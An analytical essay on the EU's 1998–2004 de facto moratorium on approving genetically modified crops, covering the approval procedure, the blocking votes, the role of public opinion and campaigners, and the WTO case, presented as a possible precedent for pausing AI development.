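# The EU's de facto GMO moratorium as a precedent for pausing AI

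## How the EU stopped approving GM crops without banning them

From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for sale, although no law prevented it from doing so. Companies kept applying, and officials kept processing the applications. Some advocates of an AI pause (a halt to training or releasing more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met) cite the episode as evidence that public pressure can stall a lucrative technology.

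EU law defines a genetically modified organism, or GMO, as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The definition comes from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which was in force for the first four years of the halt. Most of the disputed products were maize, oilseed rape, soybean and cotton lines with inserted genes that let them survive a weedkiller or resist insects. The directive did not cover plants bred through mutagenesis, in which breeders provoke random mutations and keep the useful ones.

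The directive required prior authorisation, so nobody could sell a GMO until a public body had approved it. Opponents of a product didn't have to win a vote to ban it, because it stayed off the market for as long as no approval came. Inaction on approvals therefore produced a de facto moratorium, which no EU institution formally adopted.

### The route through Directive 90/220

An application went through up to six steps, and somebody could stall it at nearly all of them.

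1. A company applied to the national authority of the member state where it meant to sell first, and supplied a risk assessment. The authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to forward it, with a favourable opinion, to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The clock stopped whenever the authority was waiting for more information from the company, so an authority in no hurry could keep asking.
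2. The Commission circulated the file to the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first authority gave its consent and the company could sell across the whole EU. A single reasoned objection, if the national authorities could not settle it among themselves, moved the decision up to the EU level.
3. The Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of member-state representatives. The directive set no date by which the Commission had to do this. If a qualified majority (a weighted vote, explained below) backed the draft, the Commission adopted it.
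4. Without that majority, the Commission had to send the proposal to the Council, where the member states' ministers voted with the same weights. They had three months.
5. If the Council failed to act in that time, the proposal returned to the Commission, which could approve the product alone.
6. The national authority that had taken the original application then issued the written consent. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, notes that in some cases a product had cleared every earlier step and the authority simply never issued it.

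No time limit applied to the procedure as a whole. Applications stalled at various stages, and in most cases, according to Wüger, several member states were repeatedly asking the applicant for more information. Eighteen products had earlier received final consent, according to the European Communities (2004), the EU's name in trade disputes. From 1997, GM foods had their own law, Regulation 258/97, with much the same sequence of national assessment, objections, committee, Council and Commission.

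### The June 1999 declarations and the votes behind them

EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to agree a stricter replacement for the directive. Greece had said beforehand that it would ask for a temporary ban on new varieties (Coss 1999), and France also wanted a halt. They did not get a formal halt. The Council's lawyers advised that a moratorium suspending the existing directive was not possible, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1999). So the governments that wanted a halt wrote their intentions into the minutes.

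Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg signed the stronger text, which eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces in English. The five governments cited the need to tighten the framework, make it more transparent and restore "public and market confidence". They asked the Commission for full draft rules on labelling GMOs and products derived from them and tracing them through the supply chain. Until the EU adopted such rules, they would act to suspend "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market".

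Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a declaration that was milder because it still allowed case-by-case decisions. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" to applications and said they would authorise no GMO until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on the environment or human health. Read literally, this was a standard of proof that hardly any farm product could meet. They also meant to apply the principles of the planned new directive at once, as far as the law allowed. Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, told reporters that the result would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

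The voting rule gave the stronger declaration its force. The EU then had fifteen members with 87 votes between them, and a qualified majority required 62, so any group holding 26 votes could block one. The table gives each state's voting weight under the treaty, its position in June 1999, and its vote in December 2003, when the committee considered imports of a modified maize from the Swiss company Syngenta.

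| Member state | Votes | June 1999 declaration | December 2003 committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | suspend approvals | against |
| Germany | 10 | milder text | abstained |
| Italy | 10 | suspend approvals | abstained |
| United Kingdom | 10 | neither | for |
| Spain | 8 | milder text | for |
| Belgium | 5 | milder text | abstained |
| Greece | 5 | suspend approvals | against |
| Netherlands | 5 | milder text | for |
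| Portugal | 5 | neither | against |
| Austria | 4 | milder text | against |
| Sweden | 4 | milder text | for |
| Denmark | 3 | suspend approvals | against |
| Finland | 3 | milder text | for |
| Ireland | 3 | neither | for |
| Luxembourg | 2 | suspend approvals | against |

The five states that promised to suspend approvals held 30 votes, four more than they needed to block one. They could still have blocked approvals without Denmark or Luxembourg, but not without both, or without any of the other three. This blocking minority existed before the declaration. Before the ministers signed it, a Commission spokesman told The Independent that the aim was to underline current practice, "that there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

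Four and a half years later, the numbers were no better. Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* described the December 2003 committee as split six to six with three abstentions, but the weighted vote was not close. The six states in favour held 33 of the 62 votes required, the six against held 29, and the abstainers held 25. Even if all three abstainers had voted yes, the maize would have fallen four votes short.

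### Why a blocking minority was not enough

A blocking minority could keep the Council from approving a proposal but could not make it reject one, because rejection also took a qualified majority. A deadlocked file was supposed to go back to the Commission. In the text that the Council of the European Communities adopted in 1990, the proposed measures "shall be adopted by the Commission" if the Council has not acted after three months. The EU's later account to the World Trade Organization (WTO) says only that the Commission "can" adopt them. On either reading, the Commission could legally approve products over the objections of the five member states.

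The Commission did not use them. According to The Independent, it had put new applications on hold even before the Luxembourg meeting. Publicly, however, the Commission maintained that it had "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures" for the dozen or more pending applications, BioWorld reported in July 1999. Ritt Bjerregaard, the outgoing environment commissioner, sent the French government a sarcastic letter pointing out that France was sponsoring several of those applications and asking whether it planned to consult the companies about withdrawing them.

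No approvals came through because the member states' votes produced none and the Commission was reluctant to override them. A summary of the WTO's later findings, published on InforMEA, an online portal for environmental law, attributes the halt to acts and omissions by the five states "and/or" the Commission, which leaves their shares of the responsibility open. As the defendant, the European Communities denied any general suspension and argued that every application had its own history. But it conceded in its brief that a number of member states had made clear that they could not vote for individual products until the EU had dealt with risk assessment and long-term monitoring.

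### National bans on approved crops

Some governments also acted against GMOs that the EU had already approved. Under Article 16 of the directive, a member state could provisionally restrict or prohibit an approved product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to consider the product a risk to health or the environment. The state had to justify the measure to the Commission, and the EU was then supposed to rule on it within three months through the same committee and Council procedure.

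Six states took safeguard measures under this clause or its equivalent in the food regulation. Austria banned three maize lines and France banned two oilseed rapes. Greece also banned one of those oilseed rapes, Germany and Luxembourg each banned one of the maize lines Austria had banned, and Italy suspended four maize lines used in food. Wüger counts nine measures and reports that the EU's own reviews found none of them justified. The governments kept them anyway. In December 1999 the EU's senior environment official indicated that legal action against the countries concerned was unlikely in the near future (Mann 1999, for Reuters). By early 2006 the Commission had still not brought infringement proceedings.

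These bans could not have halted new authorisations, since a safeguard measure could only apply to a product that had already been approved. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* is therefore mistaken about the mechanism when it describes the halt as resulting partly from the safeguard clauses. The bans and the moratorium do follow the same pattern, with governments stretching a procedure and the Commission declining to force the issue.

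### The new laws and the end of the halt

The Commission had published its proposal to revise the directive in May 1998, before the halt began. The proposal led to *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). France and Italy abstained when the Council adopted it on 12 March 2001, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001). The new directive set common principles for risk assessment, which national authorities had been doing in different ways, and required companies to monitor their products after approval. It replaced the old directive on 17 October 2002.

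At first, the new law meant more delay for the companies already waiting. They had until 17 January 2003 to update their files to meet the new requirements, and authorities then had to assess the updated files. If a company did not resubmit an application, the EU treated it as withdrawn. The new directive also did little about deadlock, since it kept the committee stage and the three-month period for the Council.

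In September 2003 the EU adopted the labelling and traceability rules that the five governments had demanded. Regulation 1829/2003 covered GM food and feed, and moved risk assessment from national bodies to the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency. Regulation 1830/2003 covered labelling GMOs and tracing them and the food and feed made from them. Formally, this met the condition in the June 1999 declaration. Yet in the December vote on Syngenta's maize, four of the five voted against and Italy abstained. The food regulation did not apply until April 2004, so they could say that the new system was not yet running. Still, the vote gives reason to doubt that missing rules were their only objection.

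In May 2004, still without enough support from member states, the Commission approved sweetcorn from Bt11, an insect-resistant maize line, for use as food. It used a power to act after deadlock that it had held throughout the halt. A separate 1996 application to market Bt11 maize under the directive was still pending that month. Wüger observed in 2006 that the Council still regularly failed to find a majority for or against approval, and that the Commission alone had granted every approval since 2003.

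### Why sources give different dates

Most writers date the halt from October 1998, when the EU last approved a GMO. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) counts only crops and puts the last approval in April 1998. Others date the halt from the June 1999 declaration, which announced a policy, but governments had begun to tighten the rules earlier. In December 1998, CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that ministers had agreed to interpret the existing law as if it included parts of the proposed revision.

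Sources give different end dates for the moratorium. The WTO (2006) summarised its panel as finding a moratorium "between June 1999 and August 2003". August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel to hear the complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, and EU policy did not change that month. Sources that give 2004 use the Bt11 approval as the end date. The halt lasted about five years and seven months from the last approval before it to the Bt11 approval, while the period in the panel's finding is a little over four years.

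### What the halt left alone

The halt applied to new approvals. GMOs that already had consent kept it, and that consent was valid across the EU. Traders could therefore keep importing the approved lines and farmers could keep growing those cleared for cultivation, except where a national ban applied.

Research followed separate rules. A company or university that wanted to run a field trial needed permission only from the country hosting it. Other member states could comment on the application, but they did not vote on it in committee or in the Council, so a minority of them could not block it. Laboratory work with modified microbes came under a different directive. The EU was meanwhile funding research. The European Communities put EU spending on biotechnology since 1982 at 4 billion euros, including more than 70 million for studying possible effects of GMOs on health and the environment.

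Medicines made with GMOs had been under a separate approval law since 1993, and the June 1999 declarations did not mention them. Meat and milk from animals raised on modified feed needed no GMO approval, and neither did cheese made with an enzyme from modified microbes.

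## How far public pressure caused the halt

The usual explanation of the moratorium is that Europeans turned against GM food in the late 1990s and their governments followed them. Charlie Harrison gave a detailed version in a 2023 study of what campaigners for an AI pause could learn from the episode. In Harrison's account, alarming news and hostile press coverage turned the public against GM food, and supermarkets dropped it to keep their customers. Retailers and sympathetic parties then pushed national governments into opposing it, and a few governments were enough to stop approvals across the EU. The last step is secure because those governments formed a blocking minority, but the dates of these events make the earlier steps look weaker.

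### The trigger events of 1996 and 1997

A trigger event is a publicised event that mobilises the public, whether or not it shows any real danger from the technology. Harrison takes the term from Bill Moyer, an American activist who wrote about how social movements grow. Harrison finds three such events within a year.

The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, broke in Britain in March 1996. It damaged trust in the authorities who vouched for food, though it had no connection with genetic modification. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe the same year, and shops did not have to label food made from them. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, suggests that the two problems compounded each other, because after BSE people did not want to take risks with their food, and without labels they could not avoid GM products. News of Dolly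 the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Gaskell describes British headlines going from "The World's first" to "Hitler's dream" within a day. Within three days the coverage had moved from animals to eugenics and designer babies.

BSE did not immediately turn British shoppers against GM food. Through the summer of 1996, tins of tomato paste from the British company Zeneca, proudly labelled "genetically altered", outsold all their competitors, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). If a food scare were enough to put shoppers off GM food, those tins should have sold poorly. More plausibly, BSE made people readier to believe a later warning about GM food, but someone still had to issue that warning.

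Researchers disagree about how newspaper coverage affected public attitudes. Harrison thinks tone mattered more than volume, because papers dramatised the risks and played down the benefits. Earlier work by Gaskell, which Mohorčich summarises, suggests that volume mattered more. It found that European coverage was not reliably more negative than American coverage, and that attitudes worsened more where the number of articles had grown more, whatever the articles said. But Gaskell's data end in 1996, before Dolly the sheep and the supermarket campaign, so they can't show what caused the later shift in attitudes.

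### What the opinion surveys measured

Writers usually quote figures from the Eurobarometer, the EU's series of public opinion surveys. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell counted as opponents only those who gave the unfavourable answer to all four questions, and as supporters those who found it useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they also thought it risky. The calculation excluded everyone else, including anyone who skipped a question. Among the "decided public" that remained, opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

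Among everyone interviewed, however, supporters fell from 32% to 21%, while opponents rose only from 20% to 24%. Many former supporters did not become outright opponents.

The country figures in the table also exclude undecided respondents. Britain's 1999 figure is often given as 51%, including in Mohorčich's text, but the survey figure is 53%. The trend table in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) also gives 53%.

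| Member state | June 1999 declaration | Opposed 1996 | Opposed 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | suspend approvals | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | suspend approvals | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| France | suspend approvals | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Italy | suspend approvals | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Denmark | suspend approvals | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Belgium | milder text | 28% | 53% | +25 |
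| Spain | milder text | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Finland | milder text | 23% | 31% | +8 |
| Germany | milder text | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Netherlands | milder text | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | milder text | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Sweden | milder text | 58% | 59% | +1 |
| United Kingdom | neither | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| Ireland | neither | 27% | 44% | +17 |
| Portugal | neither | 28% | 45% | +17 |

Public opposition was higher in the five states that promised to suspend approvals, averaging 47% in 1996 and 66% in 1999, against 35% and 46% in the other ten. The pattern is loose, though. Austria and Sweden had more opponents than Italy in both years but signed the milder text, and opposition rose sharply in Britain and Belgium without either government joining the blocking group.

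The timing is a bigger problem for the theory that opinion drove policy. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, dates the second survey to November 1999, thirteen months after the last approval and five months after the Luxembourg declarations. Some of the rise could therefore be a response to what governments and shops had already done. The first survey was conducted in autumn 1996, months after the BSE crisis broke, so the rise between the two surveys also excludes any effect BSE had already had on opinion.

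Public opinion and policy did not move together later either. By 2002 support for GM food had recovered in eleven of the fifteen countries, but the halt continued. Approvals resumed in the middle of the period from 2002 to 2005, even though support fell again in thirteen of the fifteen over those years.

People also disliked GM food but did not worry about it very much. When a 1999 survey asked EU citizens about eleven possible concerns, "things being genetically modified" came ninth, at 18.1%, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. Most governments would not win or lose office over the issue. But a minister who blocked a GM maize also risked little, since hardly any voters wanted it.

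### Supermarkets moved late, and mostly in Britain

In March 1998 Iceland, a small British supermarket chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Gaskell notes that its chief executive was a member of Greenpeace. Meanwhile, the environmental group Friends of the Earth was pressing the larger chains with leaflets and media campaigns. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* recounts that Marks & Spencer yielded in March 1999, and that Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed. Nearly every big food retailer in western Europe eventually did the same.

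Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the movement's success, and that scholars of social movements had paid too little attention to targets other than the state. Schurman and Munro develop the argument in their book *Fighting for the Future of Food*. In Mohorčich's account of their argument, two decades of mergers had left a few chains dominating European food retailing and competing fiercely on perceived quality. No chain wanted to be the last one selling GM food, and each was big enough to dictate terms to its suppliers. Processors could buy non-GM ingredients elsewhere, so refusing GM ones cost them little. The pressure spread up the supply chain until farmers outside the EU were declining GM seed for fear of losing European buyers. In the United States, the more concentrated businesses were grain handlers and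 processors, which shoppers never deal with.

This convincingly explains why GM food left the shelves, but it explains less well why the approvals stopped. The first national bans date from 1997, before Iceland's announcement, and the last approval came in October 1998, before most of the British chains had acted. Harrison accepts that the retail campaign reinforced a trend already under way. A stronger claim is hard to reconcile with Britain, which had the most visible supermarket revolt but whose government signed neither declaration and voted for Syngenta's maize in 2003.

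The withdrawals did influence public opinion. Gaskell reports that the chains acted mainly to protect their competitive position and less for safety, but the British public took the withdrawals as a sign that the food was unsafe. One focus group reaction was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

### How campaigners reached governments

The anti-GM movement had allies in office, which Harrison regards as an important advantage. Green parties sat in the governing coalitions of France and Germany, and the German environment minister, Trittin, was a Green. These allies were not decisive by themselves. Germany still signed the milder text, and Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg joined the blocking group with no Greens in government.

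Campaigners' less public work with national regulators may have mattered more. According to Schurman and Munro, as relayed by Mohorčich, campaigners looked for member states that were already cautious, chiefly Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth then introduced those countries' regulators to scientists and papers that cast doubt on particular products. The regulators used the material to object to applications or ask for more data, and by 1998 the volume of such requests had brought the approval system to a standstill. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications "were really quite sketchy, so it was easy to critique them".

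This pressure came from campaigners but depended very little on public opinion. It required a few well-briefed officials in a few capitals and a procedure in which any question paused the deadline. This explanation also fits the dates better than the retail one. Public opinion seems to have mattered more to governments that changed sides. France had supported biotechnology as recently as 1997, wavered as protest grew at home, and by 1999 was demanding a suspension.

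Street protest both influenced policy and responded to it, so its effect on the halt is hard to isolate. In Britain, protest peaked in 1999 and declined as the government stepped back from commercial growing, according to Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come*. *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, which catalogues British anti-GM protests from 1996 to 2016, finds that the timing and location of crop destruction depended mainly on when and where GM crops were grown. The protests were also small. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

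### Rival explanations

Gaskell starts his explanation with the products, arguing that the first GM foods offered shoppers no visible benefit. He calls usefulness their "Achilles heel". Surveys support this. In 1999, only 13% of the decided public opposed using modified bacteria to make medicines, while 53% opposed GM food. Both rely on genetic engineering, and the same people had lived through BSE and the Dolly headlines, so a general fear of gene technology would have reduced support for both. In 2005, Gaskell and colleagues found that 56% of respondents were willing to buy GM food if it were healthier, but only 36% if it were cheaper.

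The lack of benefit to consumers cannot explain why Europe and America differed, because Americans were eating much the same products and gaining no more from them. Vogel reports in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that by late 1999 about 60% of the food in American grocery stores came from GM seed, yet only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. The lack of benefit made GM food easy to attack, but a halt also required opponents to attack it and a political system in which their attacks could have some effect.

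Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, try to explain this difference between the EU and the United States. They give public outrage a large role because it helped campaign groups organise, but they add two conditions. First, EU regulation ran through several levels of government, which gave opponents many places to intervene, whereas American regulation was centralised and largely shut them out. Second, European food companies and retailers broke with the seed companies, so the industry could not push back together, while in the United States seed companies, food companies and farmers stayed united.

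A fight over biotechnology patents suggests that the movement against GM crops would have achieved much less under a different voting rule. In 1995 activists persuaded the European Parliament to reject a directive on these patents by 240 votes to 188. Two years later, even though anti-GM feeling was growing, the Parliament passed an amended version, which both sides regarded as a win for industry. The campaigners had to hold a majority to keep blocking the directive, whereas they needed only a minority of the weighted vote to stop a GM crop, and they kept that minority for years. The comparison is imperfect because the amendments met some of their objections.

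Some economists suspect that the halt served European producers. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) point out that insect-resistant crops replace insecticide, so manufacturers of farm chemicals stood to lose sales. They build on a 2004 paper in which Graff and Zilberman asked whether EU policy reflected the interests of the chemical industry and politically influential farmers, and whether consumer attitudes were partly a product of that policy. In support, they cite evidence that European and American attitudes did not differ much at first. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued that European farmers had less to gain from GM crops than the large farms of the Americas did, and so could do better behind a trade barrier than by adopting the technology and competing.

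Policy may well have shaped opinion, given how late the second survey came. There is less support for a protectionist motive in how governments lined up. If chemical companies had been steering policy, Germany and Britain, which had large ones, should have led the blocking group. Neither joined it, while Luxembourg and Greece, which had no comparable industry, did. European companies were also developing GM products, such as Zeneca's tomato paste. Harrison looked for an alliance between environmentalists and protectionists and concluded that there was none.

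A weaker version of the economic argument, which requires no conspiracy, is still plausible. Graff and Zilberman observed that Europeans held relatively few inventions in crop science, so stronger patents on GM plants had few domestic supporters. The same lack of support may help explain why so few governments tried hard to break the deadlock over approvals.

Vogel's explanation gives less weight to the events of 1996 and 1997. Until the mid-1980s the United States generally regulated health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe did, but after that Europe was often stricter. On this view, GM crops arrived just as European regulation was becoming more political and regulators were losing trust in industry and scientists. The requirement for prior authorisation dates from 1990, well before most Europeans had an opinion on GM crops.

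### Harrison's estimate

Harrison, one of the few people to have quantified protest's contribution, estimates that it raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate appears in a companion post to Harrison's study of the GM case, which drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. The post compares several technologies that met with protest. Harrison's range is lower for Germany's exit from nuclear power (10 to 30 points) and higher for Britain's tightening of its climate targets in 2019 (40 to 70). Harrison discloses having taken part in AI protests and reports having tried to limit the influence of this on the work.

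Harrison first defined protest's influence as 100% minus the probability that the technology would have been restrained anyway. A reader pointed out in the comments that this treats the outcome as certain once the protests had taken place, merely because it happened. If the moratorium had a 50% chance without protest and an 80% chance with it, protest contributed 30 percentage points, but the formula gives 50. Unless protest made the moratorium inevitable, the formula overstates its effect, and nobody can tell by how much without separately estimating the probability with protest. Harrison agreed and redefined the measure as the probability with protest minus the probability without it.

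The new definition is right, but it needs two estimates instead of one, and Harrison gives only the difference between them. Both estimates are judgements, and no experiment or statistical comparison supports the range, so it is best read as one informed person's opinion.

Much also depends on what counts as protest, a word Harrison uses broadly to cover public advocacy and the work of campaign organisations as well as demonstrations. An estimate of 30 to 50 points is believable on that definition, which covers the scientific briefings that helped Austria, Denmark and others to stall applications. Kurzer and Cooper (2007), in *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, likewise credit campaign groups with deflecting the Commission for a time, though they attribute this to "peculiar circumstances" and call it a rare achievement in EU policymaking. The figure looks too high for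 marches and crop destruction alone, because approvals had already stopped by the time British protest peaked, and the British government was never part of the blocking minority.

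## The WTO ruling and what lasted after approvals resumed

On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada opened a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization, and Argentina followed a day later. American growers had sold the EU about $300 million of maize a year before the moratorium, but sold less than a tenth of that during it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). They were growing GM varieties that the EU had not approved, and grain handlers did not separate these from other maize, so almost any American shipment might contain some.

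The United States also worried that other countries would copy Europe. It argued that the halt had contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and research on them (Oliva and Zarrilli, *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, 2007).

The three governments challenged three kinds of measure.

| Measure | The EU's defence | The panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| General moratorium on approvals | No moratorium existed, and an informal practice could not count as a "measure" | It existed and caused undue delay |
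| Delays to 27 specific products | A failure to act on an application in time was not a "measure" either | Undue delay in 24 cases |
| National safeguard bans in six member states | The bans were provisional, which WTO rules allow | None rested on a risk assessment |

They did not challenge the EU law that required approval before sale, so the approval system itself was never on trial.

### How the panel reasoned

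The WTO decided the case under the SPS Agreement, its treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health ("sanitary and phytosanitary") measures. Article 5.1 requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 bars them from maintaining measures without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 8 and Annex C(1)(a) separately require countries with approval procedures to complete them "without undue delay". The WTO ruled that the moratorium breached only this procedural duty.

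The panel's report, published on 29 September 2006, found that the halt was a general moratorium because it covered every pending application. But the panel classed the moratorium as a decision to postpone final decisions. *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a one-page case summary, explains that the EU had not applied the moratorium to achieve its chosen level of health protection. The moratorium was therefore not itself an "SPS measure", and the EU did not need a risk assessment to justify it.

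Because the panel did not treat the moratorium itself as an SPS measure, it did not have to decide the much harder question of whether the halt had a scientific basis, as the trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho points out in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law. Cho argues that the moratorium was simply one way of applying the approval law, which the panel did treat as an SPS measure.

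The panel took "undue delay" to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, and the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. Regulators could take the time they reasonably needed to check that a product met their requirements. An application for a GM potato had been pending for more than seven years, yet the panel found that the complainants had not shown the delay was undue.

The panel also considered the EU's reasons for waiting. One was that the EU had not yet adopted rules on labelling and tracing. The panel answered that products did not have to meet rules that had not been adopted, and that the EU could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. Another was that the science was still changing. The panel said regulators could be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, or caution would "swallow the discipline". They could still reach a decision on an application despite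 gaps in the evidence.

The EU lost on substance over the national bans. Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. But the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products, so the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient. The EU's lawyers had to defend governments that disagreed with the EU's own scientists. Austria, for example, had justified its ban on MON810, an insect-resistant maize, by citing studies of possible harm to other insects and of pests becoming resistant. The panel found that Austria had not evaluated how likely these outcomes were.

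The complainants also alleged discrimination, but these claims failed. Argentina had not shown that the EU treated its crops worse because they were foreign rather than because Europeans thought GM crops less safe. This doesn't prove that nobody in Europe had a protectionist motive, but three governments with strong reasons to establish unlawful discrimination failed to do so.

### What the panel left open

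The WTO panel did not say whether GMOs were safe or whether Europe's chosen level of protection was appropriate. The EU argued that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before the science is conclusive, had become a general principle of international law. In its full report, *European Communities* (2006), the panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one and, citing "prudence", took no position. The panel also did not apply the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in living GMOs, because none of the complainants was a party to it.

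The ruling did not make every moratorium unlawful. The panel said a government might be justified in suspending all approvals while it assessed new scientific evidence that bore on all GM products, but no such evidence had prompted the EU's halt.

The panel's final report recommended that the EU bring the general moratorium into line with its obligations "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Some accounts say that the panel made no recommendation about the moratorium, but that was true only of the interim report of February 2006. WTO panels usually make none about a measure that has ended since the case began, and the EU had approved two products in 2004. The complainants objected to the interim report, and the panel added the recommendation because the EU might reimpose the moratorium. Cho replies that any government might bring back any measure it had dropped. That is a fair point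 in general, but it is weaker here because the EU could restore the moratorium by doing nothing, whereas a government that has repealed a law must pass another to restore it.

### No appeal, and no end to the American case

The EU did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report on 21 November 2006. The Commission called the ruling obsolete. The Commission had decided ten GM applications since the case began and was reviewing more than thirty others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. The ruling can't have ended the halt, because approvals had resumed two years earlier. The complaint may have helped end it, but the EU was finishing its new labelling rules in the same months, so the effects of the complaint and the rules are hard to separate.

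The national bans were harder to deal with because several governments kept them. The EU's deadline to comply expired on 11 January 2008, and six days later the United States asked for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EU objected, and the matter went to arbitration, which both sides then agreed to suspend. It can resume only after a further WTO procedure examines whether the EU has complied. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

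Canada settled on 15 July 2009 and Argentina on 18 March 2010. Both accepted twice-yearly meetings with the European Commission about pending applications, new legislation and traces of unapproved GMOs in shipments. In *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142), 15 July 2009* (2009), the Commission indicated that it did not expect to change its rules. Canada had already got much of what it wanted. The head of its canola industry body told the Manitoba Co-operator, in *End of EU dispute seen as gain for Canada's canola* (2009), that the EU had by then granted all the canola approvals at issue in the case, the last in March 2009.

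The United States never settled the case. It was still complaining of "undue delays" in EU approvals in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). Three months later, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), listed another EU status report on the case.

### Imports recovered, but cultivation did not

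The WTO (2010) reported that the EU authorised 34 GMOs between August 2003 and December 2010. Most of these authorisations let companies import a crop for food or animal feed but did not let European farmers grow it. The only new GM crop the EU approved for cultivation in those years was the Amflora potato, bred for industrial starch. It was approved in March 2010, but an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. MON810, which the EU approved in 1998, is the only GM crop that European farmers still grow commercially.

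In 2006, six EU countries grew about 68,500 hectares of GM maize, nearly nine-tenths of it in Spain, according to figures Oliva and Zarrilli reproduce from ISAAA, an industry-backed body that promotes biotech crops. The United States grew 54.6 million hectares of GM crops that year. In its last full global survey, for 2019, ISAAA counted about 112,000 hectares in the EU and 71.5 million in the United States, about 640 times as many. By then only Spain and Portugal were growing any in the EU, since France had banned MON810 in 2008 and Germany in 2009. Spain's area fell in the following years.

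Romanian farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM soybeans in 2006, more than the area of GM maize in the whole EU. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had not approved that soybean for cultivation.

European livestock eat a great deal of GM feed. Argentina, Brazil and the United States supply most of the EU's imported feed, and all three grow GM soybeans on a large scale. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no GM label. Approvals still affect this trade. For years the EU turned away shipments containing any trace of an unapproved GMO. From 2007 this blocked American corn gluten, a feed ingredient. The Congressional Research Service reports that European feed traders blamed the policy for shortages and high prices.

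Research declined as well. Field trials in the EU fell 79%, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium did not apply to trials. Companies presumably saw little point in testing crops they could not expect to sell. Activists were also destroying trial plots in some countries, so the moratorium may not account for the whole decline.

### The 2015 opt-out

Directive 2015/412 gave national bans a firmer legal basis. It lets a member state ban growing an approved GMO on its territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as those reasons do not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen of the 28 member states soon used it for their whole territory, as did the regions of Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

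The old safeguard bans had failed at the WTO because governments claimed risks without assessing them. A government that opts out does not have to claim any risk. The panel had also reasoned that the SPS Agreement governs a measure only to the extent that a government adopts it for the health and environmental purposes the treaty lists. A ban adopted for other reasons would fall under other WTO agreements, which do not require a risk assessment. No WTO panel has ruled on the opt-outs, so it is uncertain how well this defence would work.

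The opt-out covers only cultivation. Later in 2015 the Commission proposed a similar right to restrict the use of imported GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal. Few farmers were growing GM crops, so most governments could ban cultivation with little disruption, whereas restricting feed would have raised costs for livestock farmers throughout the EU.

### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

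The EU's GMO law also came to cover technologies that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made by new methods of mutagenesis fell under the GMO rules. A plant with one small edit therefore needed the same kind of authorisation as the maize lines of the 1990s, while plants bred by older, random mutagenesis remained exempt.

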